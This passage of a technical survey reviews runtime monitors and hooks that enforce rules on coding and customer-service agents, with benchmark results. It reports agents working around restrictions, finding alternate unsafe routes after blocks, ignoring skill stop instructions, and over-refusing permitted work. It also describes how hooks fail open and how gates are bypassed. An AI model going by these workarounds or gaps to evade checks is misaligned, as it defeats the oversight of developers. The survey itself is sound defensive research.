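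The results for the critic's own condition are harder to interpret. The paper reports 151 clean results out of 300 and the same average number of violations under both measures, so one set of figures may be a copying mistake.

The projects' tests provide an independent measure. ContextCov solved 22 tasks that the agent with the file alone failed, and failed nine that the agent solved. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.031), though it would not remain significant after a strict correction for the study's three comparisons. Extra rounds of feedback can't fully explain the difference, because the critic was allowed the same number of rounds and produced no gain. At the least, the checks did not make the agent worse overall. This may not hold for instruction files that people wrote, because a file generated partly from linter settings will tend to contain rules that a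 program can check.

### Why Rule 4 ends as a warning

Most of the steps are easy for Rule 4, on other components' storage keys, but whether a write is forbidden depends on the programmer's purpose. Flagging all code that writes to another component's key would catch the agent that changes the terminal's font size. But it would also flag a settings page, which is meant to change other components' settings, and a tool that copies a user's settings to a new machine.

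The developer could exempt those two by name, but the list would need another entry if somebody added an import feature. No list of files or keys can replace the purpose.

ContextCov therefore gives the rule, the changed code and the code around it to a model. If the model suspects a violation, ContextCov issues a warning that names the key and suggests a proper interface, but it doesn't block the change. This departs from the strict reading that Sharma applies elsewhere, and the reason is the risk of false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with the human reviewers on 85.42% of the 384 sampled violations. That sounds reassuring, but a judge that called every one of them real would have agreed on 82.81%. (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.61, so the model was doing better than that comparison suggests.)

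A warning is useful if someone reads it, but in an unattended run the agent may be the only reader. Rule 4 is then an instruction again, though it arrives at the right moment and points to a specific line.

### Who should approve a check

ContextCov stores its checks in a file that developers can read, edit or switch off before use. Its 788 checks cover 12 projects, an average of about 66 per project. If they are as long as the checks that Dang and colleagues generated, which average 43 lines, a developer would have about 2,800 lines to review, and few will do it.

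Examples are quicker to judge than code. A developer who has never seen temporal logic can tell whether the second column of the test table for Rule 3 is right. Bayat and colleagues use a similar idea for formulas. They turn the formula back into English with a fixed set of grammar rules, and the user confirms or rejects the resulting sentence. A model also generates an explanation of the formula, but the confirmation doesn't depend on it. This seems wise, since a model that misinterprets a rule can generate a fluent explanation based on the same misinterpretation.

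Models can do part of the review. *TellOnce* uses one model call to generate examples that follow the rule, break it, or fall outside its scope. A separate call labels the examples without seeing the intended answers. The system activates a check only if the labels match those answers and the check gives the expected result on every example. This should remove many careless errors. But both calls work from the same sentence and may misread it in the same way, and neither has access to exceptions the developer never wrote down. The person who wrote the rule, or someone who maintains the project, should therefore approve the examples for any check that can block the agent.

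Sharma suggests that an agent blocked by a badly worded rule could propose a correction to the instruction file. This is reasonable as long as the correction is reviewed before it takes effect. ContextCov rewrites the checks for any lines that change, so an agent that could edit the file without review could remove its own prohibition.

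## Experiments with temporal monitors on agents

A monitor for Rule 2 needs one bit of memory, but experiments are needed to show whether such monitors improve a real agent's behaviour. Since 2025, several research groups have built systems that check the order of an agent's actions and tested them on tasks such as simulated customer service, package delivery and office work.

AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is an early example. A developer writes each rule by hand as a trigger, a condition and a response. For Rule 1, the trigger could be any `bash` call, the condition could be that the command runs `npm run compile`, and the response could be to refuse the call. AgentSpec is less suited to Rule 2. It evaluates a rule when the agent proposes the triggering action. Li and colleagues, whose VIGIL competes with AgentSpec, argue that AgentSpec therefore can't use evidence from elsewhere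 in the run, such as which file an earlier step validated.

Four later systems keep a record of the run. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which runs a logic solver on each tool call before it can execute. VIGIL also uses a solver, but on rules that a model has translated from English. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents TRAC, which uses a language model to label events and temporal logic to check their order. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which writes each rule as a contract that pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee about the agent. A report can therefore distinguish an agent that exceeded its refund limit from a service that never supplied the limit.

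| System | What it observes | When it intervenes | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The pending action and its context | Before the action | Tests a hand-written condition |
| Agent-C | Tool calls, results, and facts from the tools' databases | While the model writes a call, or before the call executes | A solver searches for a continuation that obeys the rules |
| VIGIL | Tool calls, their arguments, success or failure, and part of the output | Before a call, and at the end of the run for unmet obligations | A solver compares the rules with the recorded events |
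| TRAC | The agent's inputs and outputs, as labelled by a model | When it predicts a violation (the basic version only reports) | Rewrites a formula after each step |
| ContrAgent | Tool calls, results, messages and running totals | Before a call or the delivery of a result, and at the end of the run | Rewrites a formula after each step |

### A solver between the model and its tools

One of Agent-C's rules for an online shop is that the agent must identify a customer before it opens that customer's order:

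G ∀o (open_order(o) → O identified(owner(o))).

The trace alone may not show who owns order o, so Agent-C looks that up in the shop's database.

When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and runs an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a formula about numbers, text and other data can be true. The solver searches for a continuation of the run that obeys every rule. If none exists, the call would complete a bad prefix, and Agent-C rejects it. A rule such as "close every file you open" never blocks opening a file, because a later call could still close it. If the agent tries to finish with a file open, Agent-C ends the run with an error.

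When Agent-C rejects a call from an open model, it erases the call back to the tool's name and has the model write another, with a penalty on repeating the same violation. Companies that host closed models such as GPT-5 don't give outsiders this much control, so with those models Agent-C waits for the complete call, discards it and prompts the model again. Kamath and colleagues tried both methods on the small open model Qwen3-8B. The agent completed 42.1% of retail tasks with erasing and 36.5% with new prompts, and erasing also used fewer tokens.

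The main experiment used τ-bench, a benchmark in which one model plays a customer and another plays the agent. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with a written policy for each domain. Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial tasks to each domain, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as the details of someone else's order. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent's trace broke none of the specified policies. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed without breaking any of them.

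| Field and model | Conformance without Agent-C | The same on adversarial tasks | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 23.5% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Retail, GPT-5 | 91.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 47.1% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3% | 78.4% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

With Agent-C, conformance was 100% in every case. (The paper's abstract gives 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without Agent-C, which pools ordinary and adversarial tasks.)

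Agent-C refuses every call that its rules forbid, so if the scoring uses the same rules, a score below 100% would mean a bug. The 100% score is not evidence that the rules capture the policy. For instance, some policies require the customer's explicit confirmation. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records the confirmation in the trace. An agent that called this tool without asking the customer would still conform to the rules.

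Utility is more informative, because a monitor could easily have lowered it. With Agent-C, it rose for all five models tested, including three open ones. Part of the gain follows from the definition of utility, since a task completed by breaking a rule counts as a failure, and Agent-C can turn some of those failures into successes. In one comparison, on the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, Agent-C had perfect conformance but a utility of 35.8%, while AgentSpec had 79.3% conformance and a utility of 38.7%. Agent-C also averaged 480 seconds per ordinary task with that model, compared with 333 seconds for the agent alone.

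Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote a set of rules for Agent-C from the English policy. In one test on retail tasks with Qwen3-8B, these rules produced the same conformance and utility as the hand-written ones.

Such scores can depend heavily on which rules are checked. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, against 37 policy rules and counted how often an agent completed a task in all four attempts without a violation. Claude 3.7 scored 0% in all three fields. Nearly all its successful runs broke the rule against sending the user text and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, its scores were 59%, 26% and 19%.

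### How a solver names the offending step

VIGIL takes its rules from agent skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that extend an agent. Claude Opus 4.6 translates a skill's English restrictions into forms such as absence and precedence. The model may use only actions, arguments and values that occur in the run, and ordinary code rejects any rule that uses others. VIGIL also converts the run into typed events, so reading a file counts as the same event whether the agent used a file tool or a shell command.

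VIGIL then splits each rule into one condition per event. In the video example from Li and colleagues, step 3 estimates how the camera moved and produces a result M, which step 5 uses. The rule requires the agent to validate such a result before using it. For step 5, the condition is:

if step 5 uses M, then an earlier step validated M.

In the trace, step 5 uses M, which no earlier step validated. This contradicts the condition for step 5, while the conditions for all other steps fit the facts. The solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a smallest set of conditions that contradicts the facts. Here the core contains only the condition for step 5, so VIGIL blocks that step and reports it.

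The solver's task is simpler in VIGIL than in Agent-C, where it must account for possible futures. VIGIL treats its record as complete, so the facts determine whether each condition holds, and a simple loop over the conditions would find the same step. For the same reason, a smallest core needs only one condition. If steps 5 and 9 of a finished run both use unvalidated results, the core for that rule identifies only one of them.

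Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with three other checkers on 152 labelled runs. The other three were AgentSpec, Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge of the whole run, and Progent, which gives each tool a list of permitted calls.

| Checker | Violating runs caught, of 72 | Clean runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

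VIGIL therefore caught 95.8% of violations (its recall), and 89.6% of its alarms were right (its precision). At the same error rates, precision would fall to about 9% if only one run in 100 broke a rule. The selection of runs may also have helped VIGIL, because Li and colleagues kept a violating run only if they could identify the broken rule and the responsible events in the trace, and VIGIL looks for that kind of violation.

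Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 runs of skills released by companies and open-source projects, replacing outside programs with stand-ins that only logged the calls. They confirmed 34 of VIGIL's 44 alerts. One Databricks skill told the agent to stop if a command-line program was missing or out of date. The agent's check didn't confirm a suitable version, but the agent ran the program's commands anyway. In another run, an agent overwrote an existing AGENTS.md, which the skill prohibited. Sometimes the skill itself was at fault. For example, NVIDIA's instructions set no limit on resubmitting failed computing jobs, a problem NVIDIA acknowledged. Li and colleagues don't report how many violations occurred in the runs without an alert, so VIGIL's recall on these skills is unknown.

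### Why model judges lose track of order

Claude Opus 4.6 missed 24 of the 72 violations even though it was given the whole run. On two other benchmarks, where a single action usually reveals the violation, the differences were much smaller. VIGIL's F1 score was 94.2% on AgentDojo, against 94.1% for the judge and 91.9% for AgentSpec. On SafeAgentBench, AgentSpec came within 0.3 points of VIGIL, though the judge was 9.4 points behind. VIGIL's large lead over AgentSpec therefore seems to come from rules that depend on history.

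TRAC separates the two parts of the judge's job. A language model serves as the labelling function, and a program then handles the order of events by rewriting the formula into what the rest of the run must satisfy. Take the approval requirement from earlier, ¬edit U approved. If the current step contains the approval, the formula becomes "true" and the agent has met the requirement. If the step contains an edit and no approval, the formula becomes "false", which is a violation. If it contains neither, the formula stays as it is. (Rewriting can report a violation later than the first bad prefix, because it may not notice that a formula contradicts itself.)

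Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with model judges on logs from three simulated environments, in which agents delivered packages by truck, cooked a meal or did a science experiment. The truck environment had 27 rules, such as "package3 should be delivered before package2 is delivered". They used the same models to judge the complete logs and as labellers for TRAC. TRAC with a small labelling model outperformed the largest models used as judges.

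Some judges also received the correct propositions for every step, but their scores did not reliably improve. This is the paper's best evidence that the judges have trouble reasoning about the order of events, and not just recognising them.

The comparison may favour TRAC somewhat, because the answer key came from running TRAC with perfect labels. This version of TRAC restarts a rule after each violation. Suppose an agent loads a package three times, and the rule allows one loading. By the published algorithm, TRAC would flag the second loading, restart the rule and accept the third. A judge that also flagged the third would be applying the English rule correctly but would lose points. It is unclear how often this happened.

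A second experiment avoids the problem by asking only whether a complete trace obeys a rule. Alamdari and colleagues generated random traces with steps such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", which leave almost nothing to interpret. The simple rule was that event A happens and event B happens at some later step:

F(A ∧ X F B), where X means "at the next step".

The complex rule was a tree of such sequences with 16 branches. The experiment then varied three things.

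| What increased | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | Smaller models began to fail at about 10 steps and fell to near chance; the strongest stayed accurate | The strongest models declined too |
| Number of rules judged at once, from 1 to 20 | Accuracy fell, most clearly for smaller models | The strongest models declined too |
| Number of propositions per step | Smaller models declined; the strongest stayed accurate | The strongest models declined too |

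More precise English didn't reliably help, and neither did adding the temporal formula to the prompt.

The models in these tests, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may handle longer traces and harder rules. The tested models also had to answer without tools. A judge that can write and run code could write a monitor for the rule and run it on the trace. That would be a sensible way to judge a long run, but the program would then do the checking, as Alamdari and colleagues recommend.

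### Wrong labels and missing rules

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC never reports a false violation if the labels are perfect. In their tests, labelling accuracy was 98% to 99% in the science environment and 87% to 99% in the cooking one, but only 77% to 79% for the trucks.

Temporal logic does nothing to correct a wrong label. Suppose a labelling function wrongly reports `compile` at 1% of steps, independently of one another. A monitor for G ¬compile would then raise a false alarm in

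1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

of clean runs of 200 steps. For Rule 2, one error can have a lasting effect. If the labelling function mistakes a failed build for a successful one, the monitor's bit becomes 1, and it allows every test run until the next edit.

VIGIL's mistakes show how such errors arise. In one run, the agent ran a script that created an archive and then deleted the source file, without the integrity check that the skill required in between. Both actions happened inside the script, so neither became an event in VIGIL's trace. In another, the skill restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar. The model left out "bulk" when it translated the rule, so VIGIL flagged an agent that had moved a single appointment. Recall also fell from 95.8% to 63.9% when Li and colleagues removed arguments from the events.

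ContrAgent's propositions are fixed tests, such as whether the agent called a given tool or whether an amount exceeds a limit. This avoids the errors a model could make in labeling events. Xiao and colleagues applied ContrAgent's contracts to 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken a written procedure, and caught 75.1%. The proposition that mattered most was whether the agent's main action had succeeded. When Xiao and colleagues gave ContrAgent perfect information about it, the share caught rose only to 75.4%. They conclude that the remaining violations escaped because the contracts didn't cover them.

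Fixed tests also have trouble detecting risks that depend on meaning. On R-Judge, a set of 571 records of agents in risky situations, ContrAgent reached an F1 score of 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o as a judge. But a stronger judge that could look up similar past cases beat ContrAgent. The records that ContrAgent missed were unsafe because of their meaning rather than the steps the agent took.

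### Predicting a violation

A gate can enforce most prohibitions by blocking the forbidden action when the agent proposes it, but some rules require earlier intervention. In the cooking environment, for example, the agent may pick up the knife only if it will cut something within the next four steps. Picking up the knife does not itself violate this rule, but by the fourth step it may be too late to comply because the agent has nothing left to cut.

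An extended version of TRAC therefore estimates the risk in advance. It has the model generate several possible continuations, three steps long in the experiment, and checks each one against the rule:

risk ≈ continuations that break the rule / continuations generated.

If four of ten continuations leave the knife unused for too long, the estimated risk is 40%. When the risk exceeds a threshold, TRAC intervenes in one of three ways. It can generate five alternative actions and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations. It can add to the prompt a reminder of what the rule still requires. Or it can take the next action from a copy of the model whose only instruction is to follow the rules.

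For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these interventions lowered the violation rate, and the agents still did about as well on their tasks. None of them guarantees compliance, and someone would have to find out which one works for a given agent. The method also needs many extra model calls. The imagined continuations contain no real results from the environment, so a coding agent's model would have to predict whether the next build succeeds.

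### What happens to the task after a block

An experiment also has to measure how much permitted work an agent still completes when a monitor can refuse its actions. Xiao and colleagues measured this with a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent on SOPBench, in which the agent handles requests in seven fields, such as banking and healthcare. The written procedure permits some requests and forbids others.

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Extra time per task |
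|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| A second model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The written procedure made the agent much safer, but also made it refuse a lot of permitted work, especially when the procedure had many constraints. The prompted agent completed 87% of permitted tasks with one or two constraints and 18% with ten or more, while ContrAgent never completed less than 77%. With a weaker model, the prompted agent blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks and ContrAgent still blocked 98%, though the weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks.

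In the live test, the agent went wrong on 68% of forbidden tasks without a procedure and on 2% with ContrAgent, so the contracts seem to have stopped about 97% of the violations. That is hard to reconcile with the 95 recorded unsafe runs by the same model, where the contracts caught only 54.7%. The live test used 40 tasks per field, so the recordings may contain kinds of violation that those tasks didn't. An independent test would be valuable because two of the paper's three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent grew out of.

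Other evidence on how blocking affects task completion is less encouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing agent safety. It finds that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a run. In one of the studies, also on τ-bench, monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After being blocked, agents found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax".

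Agent-C had the opposite result on the same benchmark, where its agents completed more tasks within the rules than unmonitored agents did. One possible reason is that an agent that keeps trying can get past a gate that stops 94% of unsafe actions, whereas Agent-C blocks every violation that its rules describe. Differences in the models, the rules or the feedback after a block could also explain it, and neither result is conclusive. Dantas and colleagues say that the evidence for the verifier tax comes from a single study and needs replication. They gave seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest certainty rating because each rested on one or two studies in narrow domains. Their systematic search ended in May 2026, before the papers on VIGIL and ContrAgent appeared.

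Most of these experiments also differ from a long coding session. The agents in τ-bench and SOPBench serve customers, and those in the TRAC experiments move through small simulated worlds. VIGIL comes closest, because some of its test runs came from Claude Code. In τ-bench, the label is easy to compute because the agent opens an order with one named tool and puts the order number in a fixed field. It is harder to compute for a coding agent, which can run the tests in many ways, including from inside a script. The length of a session should not be a problem for the logic, but a longer session gives the labelling function more chances to make a mistake.

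## What to give the harness and what to leave to the model

A short hook can enforce nearly all of Rule 1, but no program can fully check Rule 6, even though the two rules look much the same in an instruction file. A developer therefore has to decide for each rule how much the harness should enforce and how much to leave to the model. Checks can go in several places. The tool list determines what the agent can request, a hook can block a call before it runs, another program can inspect an edit afterwards, and a scan can stop a commit. A person can also review the finished change.

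### Four questions to ask of each rule

The harness can prevent a forbidden event only if it can observe the event before it takes effect or act on an earlier one. Otherwise, a check can only report the damage. Under Rule 6, for example, the harness can't observe the deletion, but it can check the edit that introduces the code.

Often a program can recognise only part of what a rule forbids, and then it makes sense to split the rule between the harness and the model. For Rule 3, a scanner can search for keys in known formats, while the instruction file keeps the broader rule against committing passwords of any kind.

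When a check has to run depends on whether the harm can be undone. A slow check can run after a file edit because the harness can restore the file if the edit was bad, but any check on an upload has to finish before the upload because an upload is final.

What does a false alarm cost? Suppose a check flags an action. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, H the harm if a real violation goes through, and C the cost of blocking something harmless. Allowing the action costs pH on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)C. Blocking is therefore better when

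p > C / (C + H).

In the earlier credential scanner example, about 8% of alarms were real. Blocking is then worthwhile if a leaked credential does more than about 11 times as much harm as a needless block, which it nearly always will. For Rule 1, a violation and a needless block each waste about a minute, so a hook should block only if more than half of its alarms are real. A hook that parses the command should easily exceed that threshold.

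The harness can also ask a person, which takes some of their attention whatever they answer. Asking is the best choice when that attention is worth less than both pH and (1 − p)C, as long as someone is there to answer and reads the request properly.

Here are the answers for the six rules:

| Rule | Can the harness observe it in time? | Can a program recognise it? | Can anyone undo the harm? | Cost of a false alarm | Where to enforce it |
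|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `npm run compile` | Yes | Yes, by parsing commands or recording processes | Yes, it only wastes time | Low | Hook before the call |
| 2. Tests despite compilation errors | Yes | Yes, from recorded edits and builds | Yes, it only wastes time | One extra build | Hook before the call, or a test tool that builds first |
| 3. Credentials in commits | Yes, if every commit passes through the harness | Only known formats and listed values | Only before a push | A few minutes | The commit, and again before a push |
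| 4. Another component's storage keys | Yes | The key, but not the purpose | Yes, before release | Blocked legitimate work | Check after the edit that warns, then human review |
| 5. Inventory data sent outside | Yes, at the network request | Only by over-approximation | No | Blocked harmless reports | Tool list, or a hook before the call |
| 6. Code that deletes without confirmation | The edit, but not the deletion | Only some forms | The edit, but not the deletion | Rewriting safe code | Check after the edit, then human review |

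The tool list is underused. Many runs don't need both the inventory and an outside connection, and an agent that has only one of them can't break Rule 5. If a run needs both, the harness can close the shell's network access and offer an upload tool whose only input is "ok" or "failed". Apart from what its timing reveals, each call leaks about one bit, so a limit of ten calls keeps the leak to about ten bits. Similarly, removing every way to read a password prevents the agent from committing it.

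### Refusing a call, warning the agent or ending the run

Once a check finds a violation, the harness has to respond somehow, and *AgentLTL* compares three responses. It describes a procedure as a set of temporal constraints, each with a weight, and gives a run the score

compliance = 1 − (weight of the broken constraints) / (weight of all constraints).

If the weights are 5, 3 and 2 and the run breaks only the last constraint, the score is 0.8. The harness can also use the same constraints to allow or block each call before it runs, except for those that can't be checked until the run ends.

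The experiment used 12 kinds of procedure, each requiring between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names such as `tool_a`, so a model could succeed only by following the procedure. In the first condition, the harness didn't intervene. In the second, "block-and-warn", it refused forbidden calls and explained why. In the third, "soft-block", it also ended the run after repeated violations of the same constraint.

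| Model | No intervention | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. The two that got slightly worse had the highest scores without any intervention. The paper's text calls soft-block the worst setting for four models, but by these figures it was the worst for three: Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6.

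Soft-block's score also covers steps that the agent must take, and a run that ends early misses some of them. Ending a run can't break a pure prohibition, so the poor results don't count against soft-block as a way to enforce prohibitions. They do show that ending a run can prevent the agent from correcting itself and finishing the work.

Block-and-warn refuses a forbidden call only once, which matters more for "never" rules. If the agent repeats the call with the same arguments, the harness executes it. *AgentLTL* reports that the models rarely did this. The risk is tolerable for Rule 1, where the agent may have a good reason to repeat the call, but not for Rule 3, where a second attempt would put the credential in the history. A hook for Rule 3 should refuse the call and give the reason every time, a combination that the experiment didn't include.

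Correct answers were poor evidence of compliance. Without intervention, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94.4% of the time but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. An agent that fixes a bug may likewise have ignored Rule 2.

The compliance score can also serve as a training reward. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, trained on 300 examples with a reward based half on compliance, a quarter on the correct answer, and a quarter on similarity to a reference run. On 39 tasks that followed patterns left out of the training, correct answers rose from 3 to 18, or 38 percentage points, and average compliance rose from 62.8% to 80.3%. Accuracy rose by a similar amount on tasks with unfamiliar tool names, which suggests that the model had learned more than particular sequences of names.

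The reward had three parts, so we can't attribute all the gains to the compliance score. The trained model scored 80.3%, which means it still broke constraints that carried about a fifth of the weight. This kind of training makes violations rarer, but a gate still has to handle the rest.

### Moving rules out of the instruction file

Ordinary programming tools can check code for violations of some rules, so those rules don't need a monitor on the agent. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) proposes replacing long instruction files with strict linters, type checkers and checks that run with the program. A type checker, for example, verifies that each function receives the kinds of values it expects. The agent then doesn't have to remember the rule, and reviewers don't have to look for violations.

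A type checker could take over part of Rule 6. Suppose every deletion has to go through this function:

```
deleteUserData(user: UserId, proof: Confirmation)
```

The delete function can require a `Confirmation` value that only the confirmation dialog can create, for a particular user and deletion. If the function verifies that the value matches, code that never asks the user has nothing valid to pass. The type checker rejects a call that leaves the value out. The agent could still delete records with a direct database command or tell the type checker to ignore the error, so a linter would have to forbid both. The harness would also have to stop the agent from editing the linter's settings.

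Winninger tested whether such conventions make faults easier to find, using a 500-line Python program with 11 planted backdoors. A small model, Gemma 4 e4b, found six backdoors in an ordinary version of the program and nine in a version with strict conventions. With a tool for looking up documentation, it found nine in the ordinary version and ten in the strict one.

This experiment is small and preliminary, and an earlier attempt with a simpler review prompt gave the opposite result. It also measured how well a model reviews code, not whether agents obey rules. The case for using a linter on rules it can express doesn't depend on this result. If the harness rejects every commit that fails the linter, the agent can't commit a violation the linter detects, whatever the agent has read.

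Another way to replace a written rule is to give the agent narrower tools. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured 11 kinds of unwanted behaviour in coding agents, such as editing unrelated files, creating files nobody asked for and failing the task. They compared written permission rules with five restricted tools, one of which can edit only the body of a single function. In a final condition, called CODE-KIT, another model picked the few tools and written rules that suited each task. The table shows results for two agent frameworks, smolagents and OpenHands, both running Gemini 2.5 Flash.

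| Condition | smolagents: average over all 11 | Unrelated files edited | OpenHands: average over all 11 | Unrelated files edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 12.77% | 5.33% | 18.19% | 15.22% |
| Written permission rules | 13.02% | 4.83% | 17.04% | 10.67% |
| All five tools | 10.54% | 0.83% | 15.79% | 11.78% |
| CODE-KIT | 6.11% | 1.67% | 12.31% | 10.11% |

Written rules barely changed the averages, and narrower tools lowered them somewhat. CODE-KIT did best, but it combined tools with written rules, so the tools don't explain its whole advantage. In OpenHands, written rules did slightly more than the five tools to prevent edits to unrelated files.

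Do and colleagues gave the agents safer tools but also let them keep the risky ones, their ordinary editor and shell. This probably explains why many violations remained. Adding all five tools also raised smolagents' task failure rate from 32.1% to 52.6%. Do and colleagues report that the wide choice occasionally led agents to use the wrong tool. With the tools CODE-KIT selected, the failure rate was 23.9%. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may choose better. Taking the shell away would stop agents from using it in place of the safer tools but, judging by the results of Fan and colleagues, would probably make models that handle the shell well more expensive to run.

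*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of text and enforcement. Its system learns rules from an agent's failed and successful runs, and can either give the agent a rule as advice or block actions that break it. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of laboratory tasks, one rule is that the agent must focus on the thermometer before the object it will measure. The wrong order can end the task at once.

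| Runs with at least one violation | No added rule | Rule as text | Rule as a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| WebShop (simulated shopping) | 40% | 39% | 1% |

The text stated the rules correctly and made almost no difference. The block nearly eliminated violations, but that result is partly built in, because the same program blocked actions and counted violations. The task scores are better evidence. With the block, they rose by 10.1 points on ScienceWorld and 8.0 on WebShop, so the agents also did more useful work. Neither benchmark involves coding, and both give the agent simpler actions than a shell does.

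Blocking an action was more useful when it came with an explanation. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini on ScienceWorld, sending a message after each violation raised the score by 5.7 points but didn't prevent all violations. Combining the message with blocking eliminated violations and raised the score by 8.6 points. ContextCov's feedback applies the same principle to coding agents.

Zhao and colleagues also test a new block before using it by replaying old runs and counting how many useful actions it would have stopped. Learned rules can be badly wrong. An early rule for WebShop, learned from failures alone, interfered with 61.4% of successful runs. Among blocks that passed the replay test, 6.5% were harmful on other recorded runs, compared with 23.1% of those that failed it. A developer could replay old coding sessions in the same way before turning on a hook. Learning rules from failures suits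 Rule 1 better than Rule 3, because the first failure under Rule 3 is already a leak.

### When the hook doesn't block

A hook is a program, and it can crash or take too long. Whether the tool call then goes ahead depends on the harness, and in several products it does. Anthropic documents this as the default for Claude Code, and Cursor's *Hooks* and Mistral's *Hooks* document the same default for those companies' agents. GitHub documents that Copilot lets the call go ahead in some cases and blocks it in others. The table gives the behaviour documented between August and December 2026 for hooks that run a local command before a tool call.

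| Harness | If the hook crashes | If the hook times out | Setting that blocks the call instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The call goes ahead | The call goes ahead | `"onFailure": "block"` |
| Cursor | The call goes ahead | The call goes ahead | `"failClosed": true` |
| Mistral Vibe | The call goes ahead with a warning | The call goes ahead with a warning | `strict = true` |
| GitHub Copilot | The harness refuses the call | The call goes ahead with a warning | None for timeouts |

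(In these cases the harness's usual permission checks still apply. Claude Code on Windows can also behave differently if Git Bash is missing.)

Claude Code blocks a call only when the script exits with code 2, unless the developer changes the setting. A Python script that crashes normally exits with code 1, the conventional sign of failure, so a typing mistake that crashes the script for Rule 3 could let every commit through. Mistral Vibe instead treats exit code 2 as an ordinary hook failure, so a script that blocks calls in Claude Code would by default only produce a warning there.

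Asking a person for approval can fail in a similar way. If a hook for Copilot's cloud agent returns "ask", the harness refuses the call because no user is present. In Codex, as of May 2026, returning "ask" caused an error and the call went ahead, according to OpenAI's *Hooks*. Cursor accepts "ask" from its general hook before tool calls but doesn't enforce it.

Checks at the end of a run are weaker still. Mistral Vibe lets a hook reject the agent's final answer, but accepts the answer after three retries. A hook that requires tests before the agent finishes could therefore fail to enforce the rule if the agent doesn't comply within those retries. In Claude Code, the setting that blocks on failure has no effect on hooks that run when the agent stops.

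Developers can find most of these problems with a simple test. Anthropic suggests turning on the blocking setting while the hook's script is missing, then asking the agent to run a harmless command such as `ls`. If the command runs, the gate isn't working. The test is worth repeating after an update, since the defaults may change.

### Other routes and too many refusals

A working hook may cover only one way of doing the forbidden thing. OpenAI describes the hook before tool calls as "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do equivalent work through another tool. In Mistral Vibe, the agent starts background commands with a tool called `process_start`, so a hook that matches only `bash` misses them. Agents do look for such routes. Anthropic reported in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" (October 2026) that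 in most of the cases it found, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

A check is therefore safer where the routes meet, which for Rule 5 is the network connection. Winninger proposes running the agent in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) whose network proxy permits only listed hosts, whichever tool makes the request. Anthropic recommends Claude Code's permission system over a hook for commands and file paths that a fixed pattern can describe, because the filter that decides when a hook runs may miss some forms of a command.

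A refusal can also leave an agent stuck. Fan and colleagues' harness counts identical calls in a row and sends the agent a reminder when there are too many, which is a sensible addition to any gate. Worse, *AgentLTL* points out that stopping a run in the middle of a transaction may leave a system in an inconsistent state. If an agent has moved half of a database to a new format, refusing the next step may be more dangerous than allowing it. A gate for this kind of operation should check the whole operation before it starts, or be able to reverse it.

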